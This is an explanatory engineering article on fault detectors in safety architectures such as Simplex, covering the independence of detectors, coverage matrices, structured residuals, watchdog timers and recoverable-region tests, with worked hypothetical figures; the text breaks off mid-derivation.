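# Independent fault detectors in safety architectures

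## How monitored control systems switch to a safe controller

A monitored control system runs a capable but unproven primary controller in normal operation and keeps a simpler safe controller in reserve. The primary controller may be a neural network, new control software or a human operator. While it runs, one or more detectors check for faults. A detector that finds a fault raises a trigger, and the switching logic, a rule that turns triggers into a decision, gives control to the safe controller. Engineers have used this pattern in aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles, walking robots and factory equipment.

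Even a perfect safe controller cannot protect against a fault that no detector reports, so designers tend to install several detectors and ask that they be independent of one another. People use "independent" here for at least three different properties, and a system can have any one of them without the other two.

### Faults, errors and failures

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the turn became a dive. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the student's instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above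 the ground.

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures in such an event. A fault is the underlying cause, here the pilot's loss of consciousness. An error is the wrong condition that the fault produces in the system, here an unintended dive. A failure occurs when the system stops doing its job, as it would have in a crash. A fault does not always produce an error, since a pilot who faints for a second in level flight may wake before anything goes wrong. An error does not always lead to a failure either, and a detector has to work in the time between the two.

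Either the pilot or an automatic system can fly a recovery in the F-16, which makes the two redundant. The pilot is the primary controller, and the safe controller is a fixed automatic manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. The detector in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) projects the path this manoeuvre would follow and compares it with stored terrain data plus a safety margin. When the projected path meets the terrain plus that margin, the switching logic starts the manoeuvre.

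A detector can miss a real fault, or it can raise a false trip, which is a trigger when there is no fault. In Auto GCAS, a miss can lead to a death and the loss of an aircraft. False trips matter too, because pilots who lose patience with the system may turn it off and lose its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary fly-up would probably be enough. The designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The results gave a criterion of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that begins with less time than that to spare is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

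Auto GCAS also needs protection against bad inputs. If a navigation unit has failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Additional detectors check the supporting subsystems and block the recovery when one of them has failed. Even this fairly simple system therefore contains several detectors that monitor different conditions, and some start the recovery while others block it.

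### The Simplex architecture

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a general version of the pattern in the 1990s with software upgrades in mind, and named it Simplex. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) observed in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that factories and armed forces kept outdated software because any change to a running system might make it fail. The usual safeguard at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority output. This gives no protection against design errors, because every copy has the same ones. It also obstructs upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

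Sha and colleagues distinguished three forms of redundancy. Replication uses identical copies. Functional redundancy uses different programs that give the same output for the same input, such as two algorithms for solving one set of linear equations. Analytic redundancy allows the outputs to differ, provided that both satisfy the same requirements. Their example is an airliner's oxygen mask, which works less well than a pressurised cabin but still gives passengers the oxygen they need to survive. Simplex relies on analytic redundancy. The safe controller may steer the machine quite differently from the primary controller, and less well, as long as it keeps the machine out of states in which damage or injury occurs.

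This kind of switch needs a test, an idea that *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduced with a sorting problem. Suppose that engineers have verified Bubble Sort, a slow sorting program, and have a much faster program that they cannot verify. They run the fast program inside a verified wrapper, which lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. The wrapper also starts a timer and checks that the output is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the output is late or out of order, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead, so the final answer is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

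This toy system already has two detectors, a timer and an order check, and neither could replace the other. If a program never finishes, the order check has no output to examine, and the timer does not detect a badly sorted list that the program returns quickly.

Such a direct check is rarely possible in physical systems, because there is often no single correct command to compare with. Simplex instead checks what a command would do. The switching logic rejects any command that might leave the machine in a state from which the safe controller could not recover it, and lets the others through. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which by then had more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions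 that the secondary controller can stabilise.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory system in which a neural network balances an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands upright on a motorised arm. The pendulum's state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities. Every two milliseconds, the detector computes an instability index xᵀPx, where P is a matrix the designers calculated beforehand from the safe controller's behaviour. While the index is below 1, the safe controller can bring the rod back to balance. When the index reaches 1, the safe controller takes over and keeps control until the index drops below 0.1. The wide gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth, which could destabilise the pendulum.

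In an early demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited audience members to rewrite the control software of a running inverted pendulum and add any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the architecture to a chemical vapour deposition system, which semiconductor manufacturers use to coat wafers.

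Sha lists three conditions for such results: the untrusted software cannot corrupt the safe controller or the switching logic, the safe controller always gets to run in time, and it works correctly under every fault the designers assumed. The third condition can fail when the machine itself changes. A damaged wing or worn motor changes how the system responds, so the safe controller may be unable to recover from states it could recover from before. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha proposed a modified architecture in *RSimplex* to address this problem.

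### The architecture of Biondi and colleagues

Biondi, Nesti and colleagues extended Simplex to primary controllers made of neural networks in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* (2020). They gave several reasons to distrust such controllers. A network may respond wrongly to an input unlike its training examples. The software that runs it usually does not meet the coding standards for safety-critical work, and its response times vary a good deal. This software also needs a large operating system, possibly with an internet connection, which gives attackers more to exploit. Biondi and colleagues assume that complex networks are untrustworthy and design the rest of the system accordingly, while other researchers try to verify or test the networks until they deserve trust.

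The design uses a hypervisor to divide one computer into two domains. A hypervisor is a layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and shares its processors, memory and devices among separate operating systems. The non-critical domain runs a general-purpose system such as Linux. It contains the primary controller, the graphics processors, the network connections and most of the advanced sensors, such as high-resolution cameras, because the drivers for this equipment often exist only for general-purpose systems. The critical domain runs a real-time operating system, which guarantees that tasks finish by their deadlines, and contains the safe controller and the switching logic. Both domains can read the simpler sensors, but only the critical domain can move the actuators. The system must stay safe even if the whole non-critical domain crashes or an attacker takes it over, as long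 as the hypervisor and the critical domain remain intact. Only the software in those two parts is assumed to be certified.

The primary controller consists of several neural controllers that differ in network design or training data. They send their outputs to the critical domain, where a vote combines them into one command. The vote is meant to catch unusual situations in which a single network fails. The detectors are still needed to determine whether the primary controller should be in control.

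The functional monitor is the main detector. It uses the primary controller's outputs and the sensor readings in the critical domain to check whether those outputs could endanger the machine. It doesn't need all the data that the networks use. If they work from camera images, the monitor can use their final commands together with readings from other sensors. It also contains a watchdog, a timer that triggers the switch when an output arrives late or not at all. To set the timer, the designers need an upper limit on how long the networks normally take, which a special execution engine in the architecture provides. The functional monitor also determines when the primary controller may return, using a delay or margin to prevent frequent switching.

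An optional look-ahead simulator gives earlier warning. It runs a copy of the primary controller on a simulated machine and predicts the consequences of its commands, under several possible scenarios if necessary. Early detection may allow the safe controller to keep the machine working, when later it may only be able to stop the machine safely. The system must run a second set of neural networks to do this, and it needs an accurate physical model, which some applications lack.

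Two more detectors work at the hypervisor level. The security monitor checks for attacks and intrusions. For example, it can detect when a program in the non-critical domain jumps to an instruction that its code gives it no legitimate way to reach, which is a common sign that someone has taken over the program. The security monitor can force the switch to the safe controller without waiting for the functional monitor. The health monitor checks for software crashes and runs diagnostic tests on memory and attached devices.

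| Detector | Where it runs | What it examines | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional monitor | Critical domain | Sensor readings and the primary controller's outputs | Dangerous commands |
| Watchdog, part of the functional monitor | Critical domain | Arrival times of outputs | Late or missing outputs |
| Look-ahead simulator (optional) | Non-critical domain | Simulated future of the machine | Commands that would lead to danger later |
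| Security monitor | Hypervisor level | Program execution, among other signs of intrusion | Attacks and intrusions |
| Health monitor | Hypervisor level | Software domains and hardware | Crashes, faulty memory and devices |

Biondi and colleagues describe the components that can trigger the switch as "conceived to be uncorrelated with each other", meaning that each uses its own technique to independently detect a certain class of faults.

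That is a design aim. The paper calls its architecture "visionary" and reports no experiments or miss rates. It describes the functional monitor as probably the hardest part to design, because existing methods may not work for complex machines or may intervene so often that the neural controllers become useless. It also leaves open how to choose the hypervisor-level detectors and connect them to the switching logic.

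Some details of the design also do not fully fit the principle. The look-ahead simulator runs in the domain that the authors expect to crash or come under attack, and it uses a copy of the controller whose mistakes it should reveal. The fault classes overlap too. If Linux crashed, the health monitor could detect the crash and the watchdog could detect the missing output. This particular overlap is useful because it gives two chances to detect the same fault.

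Members of the same group later built part of the system. Besides the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues tested a small rover that drove along a corridor under the control of a neural network. The detector measured the distance to walls and obstacles with lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser light. It lowered the rover's speed limit as they got closer and ordered a full stop in the nearest zone. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the detector issued the stop command within one 100-millisecond cycle. In another run, they doubled the network's speed commands from outside to imitate an attack, and the speed limits kept the rover from hitting the walls. The runs show that a detector in an isolated domain can contain a misbehaving neural controller. They do not test whether the triggers are uncorrelated, because the experiments left out the look-ahead simulator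 and the security monitor, and the team did not measure whether different triggers miss the same faults. The rover's detector and neural network also received the same lidar distances, so a wrong distance could mislead both.

### Three meanings of independence

Biondi and colleagues' sentence makes two design claims, that each detector has its own fault class and its own technique. The word "uncorrelated" adds a third claim, which is statistical. Small invented examples show how much these three claims can differ.

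Fault detectors that cover different fault classes are not necessarily independent. Suppose one program reads every message from the primary controller, using a timing check to detect missed deadlines and a range check to detect commands outside safe limits. Engineers inject 50 late messages with harmless commands and 50 punctual messages with dangerous ones. The timing check detects every late message and none of the dangerous commands, and the range check does the reverse. Each check misses half of the faults, so if their misses were statistically independent, both would miss about 25 of the 100. Instead, they miss none together. Their misses are strongly negatively correlated, which helps the designer because one check catches what the other misses. However, both checks use the same messages and run in the same program on the same processor, so both stop if the program hangs.

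Fault detectors that use different sensors and parts can still miss the same faults. Suppose a vehicle has two detectors for commands that would drive it into an obstacle. One uses a camera and the other uses lidar, and each has its own processor and development team. Both work perfectly in clear air but miss everything in dense fog, where 1% of these commands occur. Each detector then has a miss rate of 1%, and using both doesn't lower that rate because they miss exactly the same cases.

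Two detectors can have statistically independent misses even if they share their fault class, evidence, code and hardware. Suppose two copies of one checking program run on the same computer and read the same log of commands. To save time, each copy examines a random 90% of the commands, drawn separately. If the program always recognises a dangerous command that it examines, each copy misses 10% of dangerous commands and both miss 1%, as independence predicts. This independence comes entirely from the random draws, and it lasts only as long as the assumption holds. If the program could not recognise one kind of dangerous command, that kind would get past both copies every time.

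### The multiplication argument

The statistical meaning of independence matters most when someone wants to estimate what share of faults a set of detectors will miss. The usual argument is that the detectors' miss rates multiply, so two detectors that each miss 1% of faults would together miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of them, or one in 10,000.

The general rule for two events is

P(A misses and B misses) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

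The argument replaces the last term with B's ordinary miss rate. This assumes statistical independence, which means that detector B does as well on the 100 faults that A missed as it does on faults in general. That is often doubtful, because faults that escape one detector may be subtle or occur in fog, and B may do much worse on them. Detectors that each miss 1% of faults are not necessarily independent, even if different teams built them.

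The argument also assumes that both detectors can report the faults in question, but assigning each detector one fault class makes this less likely. Suppose a watchdog misses 1% of late outputs and a range check misses 1% of dangerous commands. The range check can't detect a command that is late but harmless, so its miss rate for that fault is 100%. Together, the two detectors miss 1% × 100% = 1% of these faults, the same as the watchdog alone. To lower this rate, the designer has to improve the watchdog or add another detector that can report late outputs.

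## Listing the fault classes and giving each a detector

A detector lowers the miss rate only for faults it can report, so designers need a list of faults before they choose detectors. They can build this list by identifying the hazards, tracing each hazard back to the faults that could cause it, grouping those faults by the evidence they leave, choosing where to observe that evidence, and recording how often each detector misses each group.

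A robot that delivers parcels along pavements can illustrate the steps. Its primary controller is a neural network that turns camera images and position readings into speed and steering commands. Its safe controller brakes the robot to a halt and keeps it still. All figures for the robot are hypothetical.

### From hazards to fault classes

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a robot rolling towards a pedestrian or into traffic. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers can turn a hazard into a check, using the example of a mobile robot in a factory. The safety objective is that the robot must not collide with a human. A very simple detector can check this by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses.

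Other hazards can't be detected with such a simple check. An emergency braking system in a car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can detect an object but can't distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle, so a detector that relied on the laser would have to stop the car for everything. The two can be distinguished in a camera image, but not by a simple rule on pixel values. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that such a system needs a detector for the neural network that locates pedestrians.

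In the second step, failure mode analysis, engineers go through the components and ask how each output could go wrong. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists five guidewords that software analysts use as prompts. Applied to the delivery robot's speed command, they give the following results.

| Guideword | What goes wrong with the speed command | Possible cause |
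|---|---|---|
| Omission | No command arrives | The control program crashes |
| Commission | A command to move arrives while the robot should wait | An intruder sends it |
| Early | The command arrives before it should | A clock runs fast |
| Late | The command arrives after its deadline | The processor has too much work |
| Value | The command gives the wrong speed | The network misreads the scene, the position sensor freezes, or an intruder alters the number |

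Fenn and colleagues expect that machine learning will require further guidewords, and they leave that work to others.

The same error can be dangerous in some conditions and harmless in others. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues consider an aircraft that uses cameras to find a runway. During the approach, the network must not mistake a motorway for the runway. Close to the ground, the network must not overlook an obstacle, but it matters little whether it labels the obstacle as a car or a fire truck. The analysis therefore has to record the conditions under which each error is dangerous, and the fault rates should count only errors that occur under those conditions.

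The third step groups faults by the evidence they leave. A watchdog reports omitted and late commands in the same way, so they can share a fault class. Wrong values need several classes because their causes leave different evidence. A frozen position sensor repeats one reading while the wheels turn. When the network misreads a scene, the position readings stay correct, and the evidence is in the image or the network's response to it. An intruder may send commands on time and with ordinary values, in which case the evidence is in how the program runs.

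A fault class must specify how a part fails as well as which part fails. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, distinguishes between abrupt, gradual and intermittent faults. If a position sensor drifts further from the truth each minute, its readings still change as the robot moves, so a test for frozen readings would not detect the drift. Drift and freezing are therefore different fault classes, even in the same sensor.

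Misread scenes also come in several kinds, which Ferreira and colleagues separate by how engineers can detect or counter them. The image may show an object outside all the network's categories, such as a dog when the training data had no category for dogs. Fog, darkness or a defective camera may degrade the image. A familiar object may take an unfamiliar form, like an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training images came from summer. Someone may also try to cause an error, for example by painting black lines on a road that the network will mistake for lane markings. A backup camera helps when the first camera is defective but not when the network misreads an overturned truck, because both cameras show the same truck. The delivery robot's list has a single class for unfamiliar scenes to keep the arithmetic short, but a real project would probably need to divide it.

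### Choosing where to observe

The fourth step is to decide where each detector gets its evidence. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, sorts detectors for a learned component into four types by whether they observe the component's inputs, its internal state, its outputs, or the state of the whole system.

| Place of observation | What a detector can find there | What it tends to miss |
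|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensor defects, bad light, images unlike the training data | Errors on inputs that look ordinary |
| Internal state | Unusual patterns of activity in the network | Errors that leave no trace in the layer under observation |
| Outputs | Values outside their limits, inconsistent results, low confidence | Plausible wrong answers with high confidence |
| State of the whole system | A departure from the permitted area, speed or distance | Faults that have not yet affected the machine |

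An input detector does not depend on the network, so a separate team can develop it and keep it when the network changes. The drawback, Ferreira and colleagues point out, is that the detector contains no information about the network's particular weaknesses. Some unfamiliar images cause no errors, while some familiar ones do. The network's internal state gives more information about how it has interpreted an image, but researchers have not agreed on which layers to examine, and the best choice varies between data sets.

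Outputs are easy to check, and a range check is often necessary. Fenn and colleagues warn that it may not be sufficient, because whether an output is safe depends on the situation. For example, one metre per second is within the delivery robot's limits, but that speed could be safe on an empty pavement and unsafe directly in front of a child.

Detectors that observe the whole system check the safety requirement itself. Cofer's examples are a geofence (a boundary the machine may not cross) and an aircraft's position on the runway. Such a detector can report a dangerous movement regardless of which fault caused it. But it reports later than the other detectors because the fault must first affect the machine, so the safe controller may have too little room to stop.

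Cofer adds that, in any of the four places, engineers may not be able to define detectors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. If a detector for misread scenes is a large neural network, it can have the same kinds of weakness as the network it checks.

Forsberg and colleagues propose a landing system that monitors for problems at several points. A small neural network looks for momentary hardware errors in the main network, a second detector estimates how uncertain the main network's answers are, and a third compares each output with earlier ones. A fourth uses no neural network and looks for the outline of the runway. Each detector has its own task, much as it would if each fault class were given its own detector. However, the team had built only a small part of the design and expected a real implementation to be extremely difficult.

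For the delivery robot, a timing detector observes when outputs arrive, and a scene detector compares camera images with the training data. A position detector triggers if the position reading stays the same while the wheels turn. The intrusion detector examines program execution, like the security monitor of Biondi and colleagues. Program execution is a fifth place to observe, which Cofer's list does not include because that list covers only the learned component and the machine around it.

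### Structured residuals and fault signatures

Control engineers have a systematic way to match signals to faults, and much of it predates the use of neural networks as controllers. It starts from a residual, which *Residual Generation for Fault Diagnosis* (Frisk, 2001) defines as a signal that is normally zero when there is no fault and deviates from zero when there is one. In practice, noise keeps the residual slightly off zero, so the detector needs a threshold. In one of Frisk's examples, one sensor measures the square root of a quantity x and another measures x itself. If their readings are y₁ and y₂, then y₁² − y₂ is zero as long as both sensors work. The detector can tell from a nonzero value that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault.

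To identify the fault, engineers design several residuals, each of which responds to some faults and not to others. These form a set of structured residuals, an idea Frisk traces to the engineer Janos Gertler. Each fault produces its own pattern of alarms, called its signature. Gertler and Staroswiecki (2002) note in *Structured Fault Diagnosis in Mildly Nonlinear Systems* that one residual may be enough to detect any fault in a system, but telling the faults apart takes a set.

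One way to build such a set is with observers, programs that estimate a machine's condition from its measurements and a mathematical model. Isermann credits Paul Frank with an arrangement in which each observer uses every sensor except one. If a sensor fails, its bad readings enter every observer except the one that omits it, so the unaffected observer shows which sensor failed.

Isermann also describes a real application, a valve that controls cabin pressure in a passenger aircraft. An electric motor moves a flap, and the available measurements include the motor's voltage U, current I and speed ω, along with the flap's position φ. While the motor is healthy, two equations hold:

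U = R·I + k·ω

c·I = J·ω̇ + F + L(φ)

The first equation is electrical, where R is the resistance and k is a motor constant. The second is mechanical, and its left side is the torque that the current produces, where c is another motor constant. Its right side is the torque needed to accelerate the motor, which has inertia J and acceleration ω̇, overcome friction F and move the load L, which depends on the flap's position.

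Moving everything to one side gives two residuals. Solving the second equation for the current and putting the result into the first gives a third:

r₁ = U − R·I − k·ω

r₂ = c·I − J·ω̇ − F − L(φ)

r₃ = U − (R/c)·(J·ω̇ + F + L(φ)) − k·ω

Residual r₁ omits the flap position, r₂ omits the voltage, and r₃ omits the current, so an error in one of these measurements cannot affect the residual that omits it. The signature table for a constant error in one of these measurements is as follows, where 1 means that the residual responds.

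| Residual | Voltage error | Flap position error | Current error |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose r₁ and r₃ exceed their thresholds and r₂ stays near zero. Only the voltage column has this pattern, so the voltage measurement is wrong. If r₂ and r₃ respond instead, the fault is in the flap position.

This system has to identify which fault occurred because the response depends on it. The valve has a standby motor in case the first one fails. If only the flap position sensor fails, the system can keep using the same motor and calculate the flap's position from the motor shaft. A machine that stops whenever any detector triggers would only need to detect that a fault had occurred.

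The table works only for one fault at a time. All three residuals will normally respond to any two simultaneous faults, such as errors in both the voltage and current measurements. They will also normally respond if only the speed measurement is wrong, since ω appears in all three equations. Frisk compares such tables with one in which each residual responds to exactly one fault, so that any combination can be identified from the alarms. That arrangement needs more sensors, and its residuals are more complex and depend more heavily on the model. Gertler and Staroswiecki show that if a model has no more measured outputs than internal state variables, the number of faults and disturbances a residual can exclude is smaller than the number of measured outputs.

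Some faults also share a signature. The resistance R appears in r₁ and r₃, so a change in resistance produces the same pattern as an error in the voltage measurement. Isermann reports that these two faults differed in only one of the symptoms the engineers recorded. The engineers also estimated the resistance and other motor parameters continuously while the valve ran, and with eight symptoms in all they could distinguish ten faults. Gertler and Staroswiecki explain that no number of residuals can separate two faults whose effects on the system are always proportional to each other.

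Frisk treats the signature table as a first draft. The engineer chooses a table, designs each residual to be unaffected by the faults marked 0, and then checks whether it still responds to those marked 1. Removing the effect of one fault sometimes removes the effect of another, and the engineer then has to change the table.

Structured residuals cover different sets of faults, but they can still share much of their input and modelling. All three residuals for the valve use the same speed measurement and motor model, and if the resistance value is slightly wrong, r₁ and r₃ are both off. Designers can reduce this dependence. For example, Frisk gives two residuals that respond identically to one sensor fault, but one needs accurate values for two model parameters and the other for only one.

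These methods work best for machines that engineers can describe with equations. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, calls the theory essentially complete for linear systems whose properties do not change over time. The zeros in the valve's table follow from algebra. No comparable equations connect a street scene with its correct interpretation, so the delivery robot's designers would have to find out by experiment which misread scenes their scene detector reports.

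### The coverage matrix

The last step is to fill in the coverage matrix, a table with a row for each fault class and a column for each detector. Each cell gives the detector's miss rate for that class, from 0% if it reports every fault to 100% if it reports none, whereas a signature table records only whether a signal responds to a fault. For the delivery robot, suppose that each detector misses 1% of the faults in its own class and all faults in the other classes.

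| Fault class | Faults per 10,000 hours | Timing detector | Scene detector | Position detector | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late output | 20 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misread unfamiliar scene | 10 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Frozen position sensor | 5 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Intrusion | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The rate of undetected faults follows from the table:

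undetected rate = sum over classes of (fault rate × product of the detectors' miss rates for that class)

For late outputs, this gives 20 × 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.20 undetected faults per 10,000 hours. The other rows give 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, so the total is 0.36, or about one undetected fault every 28,000 hours of operation. A fleet of 100 robots that each work ten hours a day would have one roughly every four weeks. Multiplying the four 1% miss rates and leaving out the 100% entries would give a figure a million times too low.

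The formula is valid if the detectors' misses are independent within each class. In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed for a related problem, using several methods to find software faults, that the combined result depends on how well each method works alone and on the dependence between methods. The robot's four detectors meet the independence condition automatically, because only one detector in each row ever reports anything. Independence has to be assumed once two detectors can report the same class.

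The way designers define the classes can make this assumption false. Suppose half of the ten misread scenes occur in daylight and half at dusk, and two scene detectors both report every daylight case and miss every dusk case. Each has a miss rate of 50%, so the formula predicts 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 undetected faults, but the true number is 5. With separate rows for daylight and dusk, the formula correctly gives 0 and 5. The faults in a row should therefore be about equally hard to detect, in addition to leaving the same kind of evidence.

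Miss rates are hard to obtain for detectors that check neural networks. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results across the literature, and in an earlier study some of the same researchers got unsatisfactory results from several methods that had performed well in the original papers. A miss rate published for another system is therefore a weak basis for an entry in the matrix.

### Coverage and redundancy

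The matrix shows why designers should not spend their whole budget on one fault class. With only the timing detector, the delivery robot would miss 0.2 late outputs and all 16 other faults per 10,000 hours. Adding a second timing detector with independent misses would reduce the total from 16.2 to 16.002. More timing detectors could not bring it below 16, because none of them can detect a frozen sensor, a misread scene or an intrusion that doesn't delay outputs.

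Suppose the designers keep the four specialised detectors and add a general one that observes the robot's movement and raises a trigger when the robot comes too close to an obstacle or leaves its permitted route. This detector misses half the faults in every class, so on its own it would leave 18 of the 36 faults undetected. Added to the other four, it halves every row and reduces the total from 0.36 to 0.18.

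This result depends on independence within each class. The total remains 0.36 if the general detector misses exactly the faults that the specialised detectors miss, and falls to zero if it reports all of them. The miss rates in the table are compatible with both extremes and anything between.

The general detector has a better chance than a second copy of the timing detector of reporting the late outputs that the first copy misses, because it uses different evidence. The designers would still have to test this. If the two timing detectors missed outputs independently, adding the second would cut undetected late outputs from 0.2 to 0.002 and the total to 0.162. However, a copy of the same program would probably miss the same late outputs and leave the total close to 0.36.

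Four specialised detectors cover every fault class but provide no redundancy, because their coverage does not overlap. If the timing detector stops working, all 20 late outputs go undetected and the total number of undetected faults rises from 0.36 to 20.16. With the general detector in place, the total rises to 10.08. That is still a poor result, which suggests that a second detector has to perform better than the general one before it can stand in for the first.

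### Empty rows and missing rows

An empty row is a fault class that no detector can report, so every entry in it is 100%. If the robot's designers leave out both the position detector and the general detector, all five frozen sensors go undetected, and the total is 5.31. Even if the other three detectors were perfect, five faults per 10,000 hours would still go undetected. An empty row is easy to find by reading across the table.

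A fault class that nobody listed has no row in the matrix, so the total can be wrong even if every number in the matrix is correct. Suppose the designers listed freezing as a fault of the position sensor and tested the position detector with frozen readings, but did not think of drift, which occurs twice per 10,000 hours. The position detector misses drift because the readings keep changing as the robot moves, and the other three detectors miss it too. The true total is then 2.36, more than six times the 0.36 that the formula gives.

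The general detector offers some protection here because its design does not depend on a complete list of causes. If it also misses half of the drift faults, the true total falls from 2.36 to 1.18. But the designers never tested it on drift, so they have no grounds for assuming the 50% applies. If it uses the drifting position readings to check whether the robot is on its route, it may miss every case in which the robot strays into the road, because those readings would still show the robot on the pavement. A detector that measures the distance to the kerb directly would avoid this problem.

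## Choosing a detection technique for each component

The miss rates in a coverage matrix depend on how each detector works. Designers of monitored control systems mostly choose from six techniques, which differ in the evidence they use and the test they apply to it.

| Technique | Evidence | Raises a trigger when |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog timer | Arrival times of outputs | An output takes longer than a healthy component needs |
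| Recoverable-region test | Measured state of the machine | The machine is about to leave the states from which the safe controller can recover |
| Look-ahead simulation | Measured state and a model of the machine | A simulated future breaks a safety requirement |
| Sensor consistency test | A sensor reading and a prediction of it | The two differ by more than noise can explain |
| Novelty detection | A neural network's inputs or internal activity | An input is too unlike the training data |
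| Control-flow and crash checks | Execution of the program | The program makes a forbidden jump or stops |

The delivery robot serves as the example again, and its figures are still hypothetical.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer uses only the arrival times of a component's outputs. Designers work out the longest time a healthy component can take to respond, add an allowance for communication, and set the timer to the total.

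On a real-time operating system, engineers can often calculate the longest response time. Suppose each task has a fixed priority and more urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones. A task's longest response time R is then the smallest solution of

R = C + sum over more urgent tasks j of ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

Here C is the task's longest running time, and Cⱼ and Tⱼ are the longest running time and the period of each more urgent task j. The brackets round up to a whole number, which gives the most times that task j can interrupt. For example, if a control task needs 1.6 ms and a more urgent task takes 0.5 ms every 2 ms, the control task would finish at 2.1 ms with one interruption. But the urgent task starts again at 2 ms, so the control task finishes at 1.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.6 ms.

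This calculation needs a reliable value for C, which is hard to get for a neural network on Linux. Nesti and colleagues explain that deep learning software and graphics processors optimise average speed even when this makes the worst case slower, and that networks on the same processor compete for memory. Designers may have to measure response times instead. In the pendulum experiment, the team timed 10,000 round trips from the critical domain to the neural network. The fastest took 0.29 ms and the slowest 3.98 ms, just within the 4 ms control period. At one command per period, these samples cover only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer test might well have found a slower response.

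The pendulum's watchdog checks every 2 ms whether the network has delivered a fresh message. It checks for freshness because the last message stays in memory after a crash, and a watchdog that only looked for a message would keep finding the old one. The published experiments do not include a deliberately delayed output, so they do not measure this watchdog's miss rate.

Detection can take longer than the timer setting. Suppose the delivery robot's critical domain requests a command every 100 ms, a healthy network replies within 80 ms, communication adds at most 5 ms, and the watchdog checks every 10 ms. If a reply is missing, the watchdog triggers within 95 ms of the request. But if the network crashes just after replying, the watchdog can't detect the crash until the reply to the next request is overdue, so detection can take almost 195 ms. At 1 m/s, the robot travels nearly 20 cm in that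 time.

A watchdog cannot detect a wrong command that arrives on time, or a stuck program that keeps sending the same command with a new time stamp.

### Recoverable-region tests

A recoverable-region test checks the machine's state, such as its position and speed. Designers work out in advance the region of states from which the safe controller can still keep the machine out of danger. The system has to switch to the safe controller before the machine leaves this region.

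*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose safe controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, where v is its speed and b is its maximum deceleration. Its state is recoverable if this distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

A real machine also moves between the measurement and the moment the brakes take effect. If this delay is τ and the primary controller could accelerate the machine at up to a in the meantime, the detector should raise a trigger when the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

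d ≤ v·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v + a·τ)²/(2b)

The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the last gives the braking distance from the speed reached by the end of it. For the delivery robot, let v = 1 m/s, b = 2 m/s², a = 1 m/s² and τ = 0.2 s. The threshold is then 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.58 m, more than twice the 0.25 m it would be without the delay.

#### Lyapunov level sets

A balancing machine has no braking distance, so control engineers use a Lyapunov function instead, a formula V that assigns a number to every state. V is zero at the balance point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases over time while the safe controller is running. It works like height in a bowl, where a ball that only rolls downhill never rises above its starting height. The states with V = c form a level set, and a machine that starts inside it stays inside. Designers look for the largest level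 set that encloses no dangerous states.

Hobbs and colleagues work through an example in which the position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The safe controller applies an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂, and the Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

To check it, differentiate V and substitute the machine's equations, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂. The mixed terms cancel, leaving

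V̇ = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂²

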